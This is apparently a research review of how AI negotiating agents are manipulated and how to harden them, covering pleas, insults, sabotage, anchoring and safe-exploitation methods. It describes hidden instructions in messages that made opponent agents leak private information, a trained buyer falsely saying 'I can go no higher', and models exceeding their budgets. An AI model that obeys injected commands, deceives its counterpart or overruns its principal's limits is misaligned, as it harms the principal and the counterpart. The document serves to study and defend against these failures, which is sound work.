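The measurement needs a neutral counterpart, which an ordinary language model may not be. *LLM Rationalis?* found that some of its AI negotiators made up outside alternatives, o4-mini most of all. If the supposedly neutral seller also lies, the measured loss will be too small. A simulated counterpart with a known limit and a known rule for making offers, like the one Zhang and colleagues built, avoids this problem, though its conversation may be less natural.

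If the pleading seller also opens with a higher price, the buyer's loss may come from that price rather than the plea. Researchers can isolate the effect of the plea by giving both sellers the same sequence of offers. Letting the sellers bargain freely gives a better estimate of the buyer's total loss but doesn't isolate its cause.

Chance can hide a small loss. If the buyer's gain has a standard deviation of $2,000, and researchers run 80 negotiations with each seller, the standard error of the difference is about $316. A loss of $1,500 would be unmistakable, but a loss of $500 could easily be luck. A $500 loss would reach two standard errors with about 130 negotiations per seller. If researchers try ten tactics and report the most damaging, they will also tend to overstate its effect, because the largest of ten noisy results is probably partly luck. They can correct for this by repeating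 that tactic in fresh negotiations.

### Begging and insults

An early experiment came close to this design. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) built NegotiationArena, a platform on which AI agents divide $100, exchange resources, or buy and sell an item. To test manipulation, they had two copies of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 play each other. Player 1 always had ordinary instructions. Player 2 either had ordinary instructions, was told to fake desperation and beg, or was told to be cunning and insult its opponent. The researchers ran 80 games with each kind of Player 2 in each setting.

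Pretending to be desperate raised Player 2's payoffs by about 20%. One GPT-4 buyer wrote that its funds were "so limited" and asked for a price of 45 in the platform's play money. In the standard version of that game, the buyer has 100 to spend and values the item at 60.

When the players divided $100, a player that insulted its opponent won 82% of the games that had a winner, whereas a Player 2 with ordinary instructions never got more than half. But the insulting player's average payoff stayed at about $49, because many talks ended without a deal.

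Bianchi and colleagues focus on the manipulator's gain, which can differ greatly from the target's loss. Suppose two players are dividing $100, and one of them uses insults. The insulting player gets $70 in 70% of games, and both players get nothing in the rest. The insulting player averages $49 and the other averages $21. If they would otherwise have split the money about evenly, the target has lost nearly $30 and the manipulator has gained nothing, which would be impossible in a zero-sum game. The target's loss is the relevant figure for a principal who wants to know whether an agent is safe to use.

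The experiments also found weaknesses that appear without any manipulation. When an item was worth about ten times as much to the buyer as it cost the seller, GPT-4 answered the seller's opening price with a higher offer in 41% of games, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. An agent that overpays a neutral seller this badly has little more to lose to a manipulative one, so it could score well on resistance to manipulation without actually resisting it.

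GPT-4 also made concessions to an opponent that was merely confused. In one game it offered GPT-3.5 half of the $100. GPT-3.5 replied that they should each give $50, although it had no money. GPT-4 explained the mistake and raised its offer to $60, then explained it again and raised the offer to $70. Bianchi and colleagues note that someone could feign this kind of confusion deliberately. A test that included only pleas, threats and lies would not detect this weakness.

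They also report a strong correlation between the seller's first price and the final price (0.716, where 1 is perfect), which they interpret as anchoring. But like Cosentino and colleagues, they didn't set the opening prices at random, and a seller with higher costs might both open higher and hold out for more.

GPT-4 is long out of date, so the 20% figure can't be applied to the models of December 2026. Some evidence suggests that the underlying weaknesses persisted in later models. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) tested frontier models in negotiation games and found strong anchoring on both numbers and wording. As the models became more capable, they settled into different strategies rather than converging on a single rational one.

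*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, another experiment from 2025, shows why the neutral comparison is necessary. A seller whose costs were 40 planned to act desperate, opened at 80, and claimed that going lower would mean defaulting on its loans. The buyer, whose limit was 60, reasoned that the seller might walk away "out of desperation or dignity" and accepted a price of 50. The plea seems to have affected the buyer's reasoning, but 50 is also exactly halfway between the seller's costs and the buyer's limit. Only a comparison with the same negotiation minus the plea could show whether the plea raised the price.

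*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) introduces AgoraBench, a set of tests that includes both ordinary and deceptive markets for AI buyers. If the goods and limits were the same in both, the difference between a buyer's results would measure how much it loses to deception.

### Greedy and hostile players in a group

When more than two parties negotiate, a manipulator can also turn them against each other. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2024) had six AI agents negotiate a development project with 720 possible contracts. Each agent had secret scores for the terms and a minimum total it would accept. One agent led the project and made the final proposal, and another had a veto. A contract passed if it met the minimums of at least five agents, including those two.

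In the basic version, the researchers told all the agents to compromise. In others, they told one or more to maximise their own scores while still seeking a deal, or told one to sabotage the talks. The saboteur scored most if there was no agreement. Its instructions were to isolate one party by promoting contracts that this party would oppose and others might support. With GPT-4 in every role, the success rates were:

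| Version | Talks that ended in a valid deal |
|---|---|
| All compromising | 81% |
| One greedy party | 57% |
| Two greedy parties | 65% |
| Greedy leader | 27% |
| All greedy | 26% |
| Saboteur, free to choose its victim | 63% |
| Saboteur with an assigned victim | 58% |

The greedy leader did by far the most damage, which makes sense because the leader wrote the final proposal. The other differences are less certain. With 20 runs of each version, the fall from 81% to 57% is less than two standard errors.

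The saboteur's figures are also hard to compare with the first row. With a saboteur in the group, a valid deal had to satisfy all five of the other parties. In the basic version, where everyone was compromising, a deal could leave out any one party except the leader and the veto holder. Some of the apparent effect of sabotage may therefore come from the stricter rule. Counting only the deals in the basic version that satisfied the same five parties would give a fairer baseline.

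A lower deal rate doesn't prove that anyone exploited the group. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replaced the GPT-4 leader with the weaker GPT-3.5, which had no hostile instructions, the success rate fell to 50%, a drop about as large as the one sabotage caused. The scores of individual parties are more informative. A greedy agent sometimes got more from the final contract at the expense of the other parties or the leader. The party a saboteur was assigned to target also scored lower, especially when the saboteur's preferences matched those of the two most powerful parties.

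The compromising agents could resist sabotage to some extent. A saboteur that kept proposing unpopular contracts stood out, and the others often followed the majority instead. A saboteur that hid its aims might have done better.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) studies that problem in repeated negotiations among the same agents, one of which is a covert adversary. After each game, the agents rate how far they trust the others. Some give feedback that a formula turns into a trust score, some score each counterpart on five set behaviours, and some choose their own criteria. The study tests whether agents can identify the adversary and whether they can use that knowledge to get better results. As the title indicates, knowing whom to trust is not enough to improve results, which resembles what Cosentino and colleagues found when they told agents what their counterparts wanted.

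### Games with a known solution

Researchers can also choose games simple enough that their equilibrium can be calculated. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, does this with auctions, markets and public goods games. It pits LLM agents against rational and adversarial opponents and compares the agents' results with the equilibrium. In several of these games the agents conceded too much, were swayed by anchors and strategic pressure, and often produced inefficient outcomes even when the game was simple.

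A textbook auction illustrates such a comparison. Two bidders each write down a bid for a car, and the higher bidder gets it and pays that bid. Each knows only that the other's valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20,000. In equilibrium, both bid half of what the car is worth to them. A bidder who values it at $16,000 should bid $8,000, which wins 80% of the time and gains $6,400 on average. If an anchor pushes that bid up to $12,000, the bidder always wins but gains only $4,000. The anchor therefore costs the bidder an average of $2,400 relative to the equilibrium bid, which is an undisputed baseline.

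Public goods games are harder to interpret. Suppose two players have $10 each and can put any of it into a shared pot, which grows by half and is then divided equally. Each dollar a player puts in returns only 75 cents to that player, so in equilibrium both keep their money and end up with $10. If both contribute everything, they end up with $15 each. An agent that contributes everything has departed from the equilibrium, but this is a costly mistake only if the other player keeps their money, which leaves the agent with $7.50. Distance from equilibrium is therefore a different measure from loss to an exploiter, and only the loss shows that an agent is exploitable.

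Another drawback of well-known games is that a model may have read the answer. Bianchi and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. GPT-4 accepted almost any offer above zero, which is the rational choice in theory, and sometimes named the game in its reasoning. When the researchers added an extra turn that left the rational answer unchanged, GPT-4 began rejecting offers it considered unfair. A good score on the original game would therefore have been weak evidence of how GPT-4 would respond to an unfamiliar one.

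### The risk of exploiting someone else

An agent can also become exploitable by trying to exploit its counterpart. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays paper wins an average of 25 cents a round from the player who favors rock. But if that player notices and switches to scissors, the agent loses $1 a round.

Johanson and colleagues measured this trade-off in poker. They observed how a program played, typically over 5 million hands, built a model of it, and computed a strategy to beat the model. They also played that strategy against other programs. They then computed a compromise, called a restricted Nash response, by assuming that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever does the most harm. When p is 0, the result is an equilibrium strategy, and when p is 1, it is a best response to the model. They chose p so that the worst-case loss in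 a simplified version of the game was about 100.

| Strategy | Winnings from A60 | Average over eight opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equilibrium | 93 | 56 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | 78 |
| Full response to A60 | 2,170 | −142 |

The full response beat A60 heavily and lost to all seven other programs. The restricted response gave up most of the winnings from A60 but had a better average than either alternative.

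A car seller can face the same choice when some buyers match every concession dollar for dollar. If such a buyer starts at $10,000, opening at $30,000 instead of $24,000 raises the seller's gain from $3,000 to $6,000. If other buyers would pay $17,000 after the lower opening but walk out after the higher one, the higher opening earns more on average only if more than half of the buyers match concessions.

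### When exploitation is safe

In some games, an agent can exploit an opponent without risking what it could have guaranteed itself. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, worked out when this is possible. As Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, it depends on gifts, which are moves that leave the opponent worse off even against an equilibrium strategy. The agent keeps a running total of the gifts it has received and risks no more than that.

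Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move does equally well against a player who chooses at random. So even the rock-heavy player can't be exploited safely. If the game had a fourth move that lost to all the others, an opponent who played it once would give the agent $1, which the agent could risk later on a more aggressive strategy. The agent must not count a lucky win as a gift, because bad luck is just as likely.

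The original methods depend on several conditions:

- The game is zero-sum, has two players, and is played repeatedly.
- The agent knows at least one exact equilibrium strategy.
- The opponent makes mistakes that count as gifts.
- The agent can observe enough to work out what those mistakes were worth.

Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. Jeary and Turrini let an agent start from an approximate equilibrium strategy and guarantee only that it will do no worse than that strategy's worst case. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) deals with games in which the opponent's private information often stays hidden, as when a poker player folds. The agent may experiment to learn more, but only with strategies whose worst-case payoff stays within a set distance of its starting guarantee.

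*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) adds a check before the agent uses a new strategy. The agent calculates how much a perfect opponent could win from the strategy and rejects it if that amount exceeds a set budget. A mistaken model of the opponent can then reduce the agent's winnings but can't push its expected loss over the budget. Against one opponent in a very small version of poker, a restricted response with p at 0.5 captured 46% of the possible gain with 6% of the exposure of a full response.

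### Why open conversation is different

A negotiation in ordinary language does not meet most of these conditions. Li and Huang's check requires the agent to search every move an opponent could make, which is feasible only in small games. A seller can send an unlimited number of different messages, and a single unexpected sentence may be enough to exploit the buyer.

The agent also has too little evidence. In Li and Huang's method, the agent treats a habit as a weakness only when the data show that it differs from equilibrium play by more than 10 percentage points. Suppose a seller concedes 70% of the time, and equilibrium play is to concede half the time. The agent would need to observe about 80 choices to show, with a 95% confidence interval, that the difference exceeds 10 points, but a buyer and seller negotiating over a car may exchange only ten offers. Even after a sale, the agent doesn't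 learn the seller's limit, so it can't work out which concessions were mistakes.

The evidence about an opponent may also be false. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that methods for exploiting opponents are often vulnerable to opponents who deceive. A supplier could concede easily on several small orders so that a buyer's agent learns to push hard, then exploit that habit in a large order. Regular dealings between the same two firms would provide more data than a single sale, but they would also give a deceptive supplier more reason to build a false reputation.

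The largest difficulty is defining "safe" when the game isn't zero-sum. A buyer can guarantee only that it will do no worse than its outside alternative, by refusing every price above its limit. By that standard, a buyer with a limit of $20,000 is safe even if every seller talks it up to $19,999. Its principal would want a stronger guarantee, such as never doing much worse than it would against a neutral seller. No bargaining strategy can provide that, because the seller is always free to refuse.

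## Ways to make an AI negotiator harder to manipulate

A buyer's agent can't guarantee that it will do as well against a manipulative seller as against a neutral one, but its developers can try to narrow the gap. The easiest way is a tougher prompt. In an Anthropic experiment from September 2026, which Clubic describes, 201 employees swapped books through Claude agents. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to make sure everyone got a book. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher. Running an agent on the larger Opus model instead of Haiku added 0.12. Harsh agents can also lose deals, as they did in the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran. Developers can go further by retraining the model or limiting what it can decide.

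### Training on outcomes

Developers usually train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward a model for being agreeable. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* instead rewarded a buyer for the money it saved. The buyer was Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For a deal at price P, its reward was

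R = (B − P) / |B − C|,

where B is the buyer's budget and C is the seller's cost. When a deal is possible, R is the buyer's share of the surplus. When the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget, any deal gives a negative reward, so the buyer does best to walk away. Talks that ended without a deal earned 0. If the buyer offered more than its budget or broke the required format, the talks ended at once and it received −1.

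In each round of training, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products from Amazon listings. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and software prevented it from selling below cost. The training algorithm compared the results of the eight negotiations for each product and made the buyer more likely to repeat what it had done in the more successful ones. The researchers ran about 60 rounds, or roughly 30,000 negotiations.

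The buyer first learned to make very low opening offers, and by about round 12 they were so low that many talks failed. Around round 20 it began to raise them. After round 30 it lowered them again but still reached a deal in about 90% of talks. The researchers credit better persuasion, though persistence may explain some of the improvement.

In one test, the model had a budget of $56 to buy a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50, then announced that $56 was its maximum and paid it. The trained model offered $10, $25 and then $30, said "I can go no higher" although it had another $26 to spend, and got the cologne for $30. The reward did not discourage lying, so a firm that wants an honest agent would have to add a penalty for it.

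The researchers then changed the seller's instructions. One version of the seller had to beg in every message, another had to insult and threaten the buyer, and a third had to refuse almost every offer. The average rewards were:

| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.499 | 0.117 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.126 | −0.001 |
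| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.013 | −0.017 | −0.158 | −0.369 |

The study's appendix gives GPT-5.4 higher scores against the insulting and unyielding sellers, 0.227 and 0.026.

The trained buyer scored highest against every seller, but it already had much of that lead against the neutral seller. When the seller begged, the trained buyer's score fell by 0.071 and GPT-5.4's by 0.022, a difference that could be due to chance. When the seller was insulting, the trained buyer's score fell by 0.267, and GPT-5.4's fell by either 0.276 or 0.175, depending on which of its two scores is right. The trained buyer kept 65% of its neutral score against insults, compared with 31% or 56% for GPT-5.4. Both buyers' scores fell most against the unyielding seller, but refusing offers is hard bargaining rather than manipulation.

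The training therefore seems mainly to have taught the buyer to concede less. Its deal rate fell from 92% with neutral sellers to 77% with begging ones, while GPT-5.4's fell only from 92% to 89%. This suggests that the trained buyer held firm against pleas and lost some deals as a result. (The published deal rates and surplus shares for the begging test don't multiply to the published reward, so we can't use them to work out how much of the loss in reward came from worse prices.) The trained buyer still raised its offers and closed most deals, unlike a rigid buyer who never moves.

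Researchers could test whether the buyer can also recognise manipulation by having some sellers plead for a higher price and others prove that their costs have risen. A buyer that merely concedes less would resist both, while one that can tell them apart would pay more only when shown proof.

The trained buyer's skill carried over to a seller it hadn't trained against. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer scored 0.408, compared with 0.182 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. But none of the sellers had instructions to invent facts, forge documents or issue commands. This kind of training addresses giving in to pressure, and there is no evidence yet that it helps with false beliefs or instruction injection.

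### Letting a formula set the price

Developers can also keep the language model from setting prices. In the freight system that Nguyen and colleagues designed, a formula sets every offer and determines which of the carrier's prices to accept. The language model only puts the offers into words. A carrier's story about a broken axle can't change the broker's offer, because the formula doesn't take stories as an input.

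The formula sets the broker's concession schedule. Its shape parameter, b, is 3 divided by the percentage gap between the broker's lowest price and its target. With a gap of 1%, b is 3 and the broker concedes early because it has little to gain by holding out. With a gap of 9%, b is 1/3 and the broker holds firm until late.

Because b depends on the target, raising the target can make the next offer lower than the last. Suppose a broker with a lowest price of $2,000 and a target of $2,060 has offered $2,018 in round 3 of 10. The market then tightens and the target rises to $2,180. Recalculating would give an offer of about $2,012 in round 4, even though the broker can now pay more. The system instead finds the first point on the new schedule that is no lower than the last offer, which gives about $2,022, and continues from there.

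Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with GPT-OSS 20B, a small language model that set its own prices. The formula saved more on each deal (69% of the price range, against 64% for the language model) but reached a deal slightly less often (64% of the time, against 70%). Much of the language model's advantage in reaching deals came from stubborn carriers, which opened high, made one large concession and then barely moved. The language model reached a deal with these carriers 61% of the time, compared with 24% for the formula.

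The researchers argue that the formula also defends against instruction injection, because it never processes carriers' messages. That is true of the formula, but they didn't test the defence with an attack, and their simulated broker used message templates instead of a language model. A working system has to turn a carrier's words into a number. If a language model does this, a carrier could try to make it misread the price. The model that writes the broker's messages could also promise something the formula doesn't control, such as faster payment.

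A formula that ignores lies also ignores relevant facts. If a road closure adds 100 miles to the trip, the broker's offers will stay the same until the pricing system is updated. A carrier who has worked out the schedule of offers can also wait for the higher ones.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) reports a tournament in a simulated freight market, run to see how well different kinds of program bargain. The same nine programs played both the shippers, who had goods to move, and the carriers. Each shipper negotiated with every carrier at once. A matching procedure then paired them so that no shipper and carrier would both have preferred each other to the partners they got. A program could therefore agree on a price and still lose the job to a rival.

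The results for five of the carriers show how much a program's design matters. The margin is the price minus the route's reference price, and an unmatched carrier scores zero.

| Carrier program | Average margin, balanced market | Matched, balanced market | Matched, shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fixed rules | −$46 | 93% | 94% |
| Optimiser that tracks the other side's offers | $84 | 80% | 69% |
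| Model trained to imitate the optimiser | $99 | 79% | 62% |
| Reinforcement learning, one-on-one | $90 | 62% | 16% |
| Reinforcement learning, with rivals | $29 | 92% | 92% |

The simple rules won many jobs, but at bad prices. The program that learned in one-on-one talks earned good margins in a balanced market but won few jobs when carriers had to compete for scarce shippers. It had never learned that a shipper could agree to its price and then choose a cheaper carrier. The Qwen3 buyer also trained in one-on-one talks, so it might lose more deals to rival buyers than its test scores suggest.

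The researchers then put nine language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, into smaller markets alongside the simple rules, the optimiser and its imitator. The language models did significantly worse than the optimiser or the imitator in 32 of 36 comparisons and never did significantly better. They lost ten comparisons against the simple rules and won four, and the other four were unclear. Two of the four wins came from models that often failed to get a match and so scored zero, while the rules averaged a loss.

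The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, earned an average of $1,264 as a shipper, compared with $1,163 earned with the simple rules, although the difference could be due to chance. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got a match only 2.5% of the time because it kept exceeding the 90-second reply limit on the researchers' workstation.

All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the tournament can't show how current leading models would compare. The players also exchanged only numbers, so the results contain no evidence about persuasion. They do suggest that a firm can hand pricing to a well-designed program without losing bargaining skill, at least if the alternative is a small language model.

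### Limited authority

A simpler safeguard is to let the agent bargain freely up to a limit it has no power to exceed. Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that such a limit can also help a negotiator get a better price.

In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The seller may not believe that $16,000 is the buyer's limit. The buyer can make it a real limit through a binding bet with a third person, forfeiting $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them, so a seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. An agent would have the same advantage if its board had authorised no more than $16,000 and could not meet again for months, and the seller knew this.

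The argument depends on four premises:

1. The agent really can't exceed the limit, and nobody will raise it in time.
2. The counterpart learns of the limit before making a binding commitment of its own.
3. The counterpart believes that the limit is real.
4. A deal within the limit is still better for the counterpart than no deal.

If all four are true, the counterpart does best to concede.

Software can enforce a budget that a model may exceed if it is only stated in the prompt. In the reinforcement-learning study, Llama 3.3 70B offered more than its budget in 16% of talks with neutral sellers, 37% with insulting sellers and 52% with unyielding ones. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning never did. A payment system that rejects any price above the budget would protect the principal whichever model the agent ran on.

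The principal also has to keep the limit fixed. In Schelling's example, a buyer bets a third person that he won't pay more than a certain price. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. Similarly, a seller facing an AI agent could phone the firm that runs it, and sellers will soon learn to do this if the firm raises the limit for everyone who calls.

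Convincing the seller that the agent's limit is real is harder, since any agent can claim to have no authority to pay more. A document signed by the firm would be better evidence, but it should state only what the agent may agree to. If it also gave the firm's true reservation value, the seller would know how much more the firm could pay and would have a reason to call the firm directly.

The greatest risk is that both sides bind themselves. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, each of whom signs a final offer before the other's arrives. Firms that set up their agents in advance could easily do the same. Suppose a car is worth $20,000 to the buyer and $14,000 to the seller. If the buyer's agent can't go above $16,000 and the seller's can't go below $18,000, the talks fail and the parties lose a $6,000 surplus. In a formal model that Dutta (2024) built on Schelling's theory,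 incompatible demands lead to delay and then to costly concessions.

A buyer can calculate how much risk of an impasse is worth taking. If ordinary bargaining would reliably produce a price of $17,000, the buyer gains $3,000. A binding limit of $16,000 raises the gain to $4,000 if the talks reach a deal, but it sometimes causes an impasse. The limit is worthwhile only if that happens in less than a quarter of the talks.

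Schelling considered a secret commitment a needless loss of flexibility, because it can't influence the other side. But even a secret limit gives an agent some protection against manipulation, because it caps the price the agent can pay. Within that limit, a seller can still talk the agent up from $15,000 to $16,000, or sell it a car that is worth only $9,000 because of a hidden fault.

### Checking what the counterpart says

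An agent that asks for proof doesn't have to judge whether a claim is true from its wording alone. Schelling observed that true claims are usually easier to prove than false ones. For example, a company can prove its real costs with audited accounts, but it would have no honest accounts to support a false figure.

The value of checking depends on how well the proof separates honest counterparts from liars. In the earlier example, a seller claimed to have an offer of $17,000 from someone else. A buyer gained $2,500 by believing a genuine offer and lost $1,000 by believing a false one. Suppose 100 sellers make this claim and 40 of them are telling the truth. When the buyer asks for proof, 36 of the 40 can provide it, and 6 of the 60 liars produce a convincing forgery. Compared with believing nobody, the average gains are:

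- **Believing everyone:** (40 × $2,500 − 60 × $1,000) / 100 = $400
- **Believing only those with proof:** (36 × $2,500 − 6 × $1,000) / 100 = $840

Asking for proof is therefore worth up to $440 per negotiation, less the cost of the time it takes. But if 50 of the 60 liars can forge proof, the gain from believing those with proof falls to $400, and the check is worth nothing. The agent then needs to confirm the claim with a source the seller doesn't control, such as the rival bidder, using contact details the agent found itself. The same precaution would have helped the AI shopkeeper that accepted forged board minutes from a customer.

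The agent can't check what a seller says about their reservation value, or much of what people say about their personal circumstances. For these claims, the agent can ask whether the principal would want to pay more even if the claim were true. A seller's unpaid rent doesn't make a car more valuable, so a firm's agent doesn't need to find out whether the rent is really due.

There is some evidence that checks help. Anthropic attributed much of its shop's recovery to compulsory checks, although it had made other changes at the same time.

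### Keeping the counterpart's text apart from instructions

Fact-checking doesn't help an agent that mistakes its counterpart's message for an order. Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition hid instructions in its messages that made its opponents reveal private information.

The usual precaution is to put the principal's instructions in the system prompt and label everything from the counterpart as the other side's words. The car seller that gave its car away in 2023 instead received its instructions and the buyer's messages in the same chat. Labels make it clearer who is speaking, but the model still reads the counterpart's text and may obey it.

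A stricter design uses two models. The first, a reader, has no access to confidential information and can't make offers. It turns each message into a form with fields for the price, the delivery date and any factual claims. The second model, which makes the decisions, receives only the form. If a buyer writes "accept $5,000 and end the talks", the form might record an offer of $5,000, but it has no field for the command. An attacker could still get the reader to record the wrong price, so the software should ask the counterpart to confirm the figures before any deal becomes binding.

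Developers can also hide the reservation value from the model that writes the messages. If a separate program chooses each offer and passes only that offer to the model, the model can't reveal the limit. This would address a weakness that *LLM Rationalis?* found in several AI sellers, which revealed their limits early in the talks.

A strict form loses detail. A seller might offer to include winter tyres if the buyer collects the car by Friday, but a form without an entry for tyres would omit this useful trade. The form also lets false claims through. A false claim that the doors are rusty contains no command, so separating text from instructions does not stop it.

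### Returning to the principal

When an agent can't resolve a doubt, it can ask its principal. It might do so when a price passes a set threshold, when the counterpart adds a new term, or when someone claims authority over the agent.

Human approval takes time, so a firm with thousands of negotiations has to choose which deals to review. Suppose manipulation affects 2% of deals and costs $1,500 per affected deal, and a reviewer catches two thirds of the cases. Reviewing every deal saves an average of $20 per review. If software can flag the most suspicious 10% of deals, and these include 80% of the manipulated ones, reviewing only the flagged deals saves an average of $160 per review. The reviewer also has to be independent of the agent. The AI boss that Anthropic put in charge of its AI shopkeeper ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and approved most requests for leniency.

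Requiring approval can also undermine limited authority. If a seller knows that the agent can ask for more money, a refusal at $16,000 isn't final, and the seller has a reason to keep pushing. A firm can avoid this by letting the reviewer reject a deal or lower the limit during the talks, but never raise it. The firm will then miss some good deals above the limit. Sellers may also make fewer concessions to an agent whose acceptance isn't final.

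The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic was seeking legal advice on how its agents should negotiate. The company wanted to know how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which summarises the report. It was considering how often an agent should seek human guidance and how to judge whether other AI systems are reliable without growing ever more suspicious of them. It was also considering giving agents digitally signed documents that confirm the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. Anthropic declined to comment. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking and describes options under discussion.

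Too much suspicion would also cost the user money, as in the example of the rival offers. An agent that has caught one seller lying should lower its estimate of how many sellers are honest, but only slightly, because a single lie is weak evidence about the next seller.

A signed document could help with limited authority and false claims of authority. It would show the counterpart what the agent may agree to and give the agent a fixed record to compare with any new "instructions" that arrive during the talks. The signature would not prove that the agent had understood the document. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that Anthropic's researchers have compared AI agents with stockbrokers, who in the United States must seek the best available price for their clients and pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether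 each agent understands what its client wants.

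## Whether results from AI opponents hold for people

The sellers that begged, insulted and stalled in the tests of the trained Qwen3 buyer were all language models, as were the counterparts in most of the other experiments described so far. Researchers use models because this lets them run thousands of negotiations quickly and give every counterpart the same instructions. But many firms will want agents to bargain with human customers and suppliers, and an agent that does well against a model may not do well against a person.

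A result carries over fully only if three things are true:

1. People use much the same tactics as the model that stands in for them.
2. People react to the agent's offers and messages much as the model does.
3. People want what the researchers told the model to want, which is usually as much money or as many points as possible.

Some results from AI opponents should hold for people because an LLM agent receives its counterpart's messages as text, whoever wrote them. If a model's plea about unpaid rent gets an extra $1,500 out of an AI buyer, a person who types the same words should get about the same. People can therefore exploit a weakness that a model exposes, as long as they think of the tactic.

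Evidence that an agent is hard to exploit transfers less well to people, because they may try tactics that the AI opponent never did. Visitors to the 2023 car sale made up a catastrophe and said that only a free car could prevent it, and Anthropic's employees goaded an AI shopkeeper into selling metal cubes at a substantial loss.

### One experiment with simulated and real users

In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment with simulated users and with people. In 2,000 simulated conversations, GPT-4o played both the AI agent and its human user. Then 290 people recruited online talked to AI agents set up the same way.

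Two of the five scenarios were job negotiations, in which an AI hiring manager and a candidate had to agree on a salary and a start date. In the "high-stakes" version, every point one side gained was a point the other lost. In the "low-stakes" version, the start date was worth up to 2,400 points to the manager but only 800 to the candidate, so both could gain by trading a later date for a higher salary. If they changed a deal of $110,000 and 1 June, the candidate's preferred date, to $115,000 and 1 August, the candidate would gain 700 points and the manager 900.

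In the other three scenarios, the AI had a reason to mislead the user. For example, a sales agent could sell more by hiding that a product was unsuitable.

The researchers varied the AI's warmth, expertise, adaptability, attention to what the user might be thinking, and transparency. A transparent agent sometimes showed the user some of the reasoning behind its messages. In the simulations, the researchers told GPT-4o how extraverted and agreeable the simulated user should be, while the real participants filled in a personality questionnaire.

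In the simulated job negotiations, the candidate's personality mattered most, and the AI's settings made little difference. Agreeable candidates used more empathic language and earned fewer points. With real people, the AI's settings had the strongest effects, especially transparency, and personality mattered less. A firm that had run only the simulation might have worried about candidates' personalities and paid little attention to how transparent its agent was.

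When the agent in the sales scenario showed its reasoning, its scores for truthfulness and for how much the customer learned fell with simulated customers but rose with real ones. A language model scored all the transcripts. Perhaps real customers who could see the agent considering whether to hide something asked about it, though the researchers did not test this.

The comparison is weaker for personality than for transparency. Half of the simulated users were disagreeable, but only 9 of the 116 people in the job negotiations were, which left little chance of detecting an effect of agreeableness. The study also had only about 12 people for each combination of scenario and AI setting, and its method for estimating causal effects does not test for statistical significance, so any one of the reversals could be due to chance. The evidence that people and simulated users differ is more convincing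 as a whole, because transparency was among the strongest influences on people in all five scenarios.

The study also raises doubts about using a model as the judge. In the sales scenario, transparency raised the language model's rating of the agent's truthfulness but lowered the customers' own rating. Both ratings may be reasonable, since an agent that reveals its motives may say fewer false things and still lose the trust of someone who now knows what it wants. Researchers who want to know whether an agent's counterparts are satisfied therefore have to ask them.

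A simulation may get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. Cohen and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology experiments in which language models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but at two to three times the size found in people.

### Equal totals from different trades

If models used the same tactics as people, they should behave similarly in the same game. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* tested this with 216 people, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Bayesian program written for the game.

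Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. For each other colour, every player had a private value between 10 cents and $1. If one player valued blue chips at 20 cents and another valued them at 90 cents, moving a blue chip from the first to the second created 70 cents of surplus. Players took turns proposing swaps, with nine proposals per game. People received their gains from one of their two games in real money.

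The researchers calculated the largest total gain possible if all values were public and nobody ended up worse off. In the three-colour version, groups of people captured 59% of it and groups of GPT-4o agents captured 62%. Groups of Bayesian agents captured between 74% and 80%, depending on the number of colours.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals through different trades. People mostly asked for about as many chips as they offered. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and made more proposals that would have left them worse off. Other language models usually accepted. Agents that gave away chips early couldn't make better trades later. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the others often refused their proposals.

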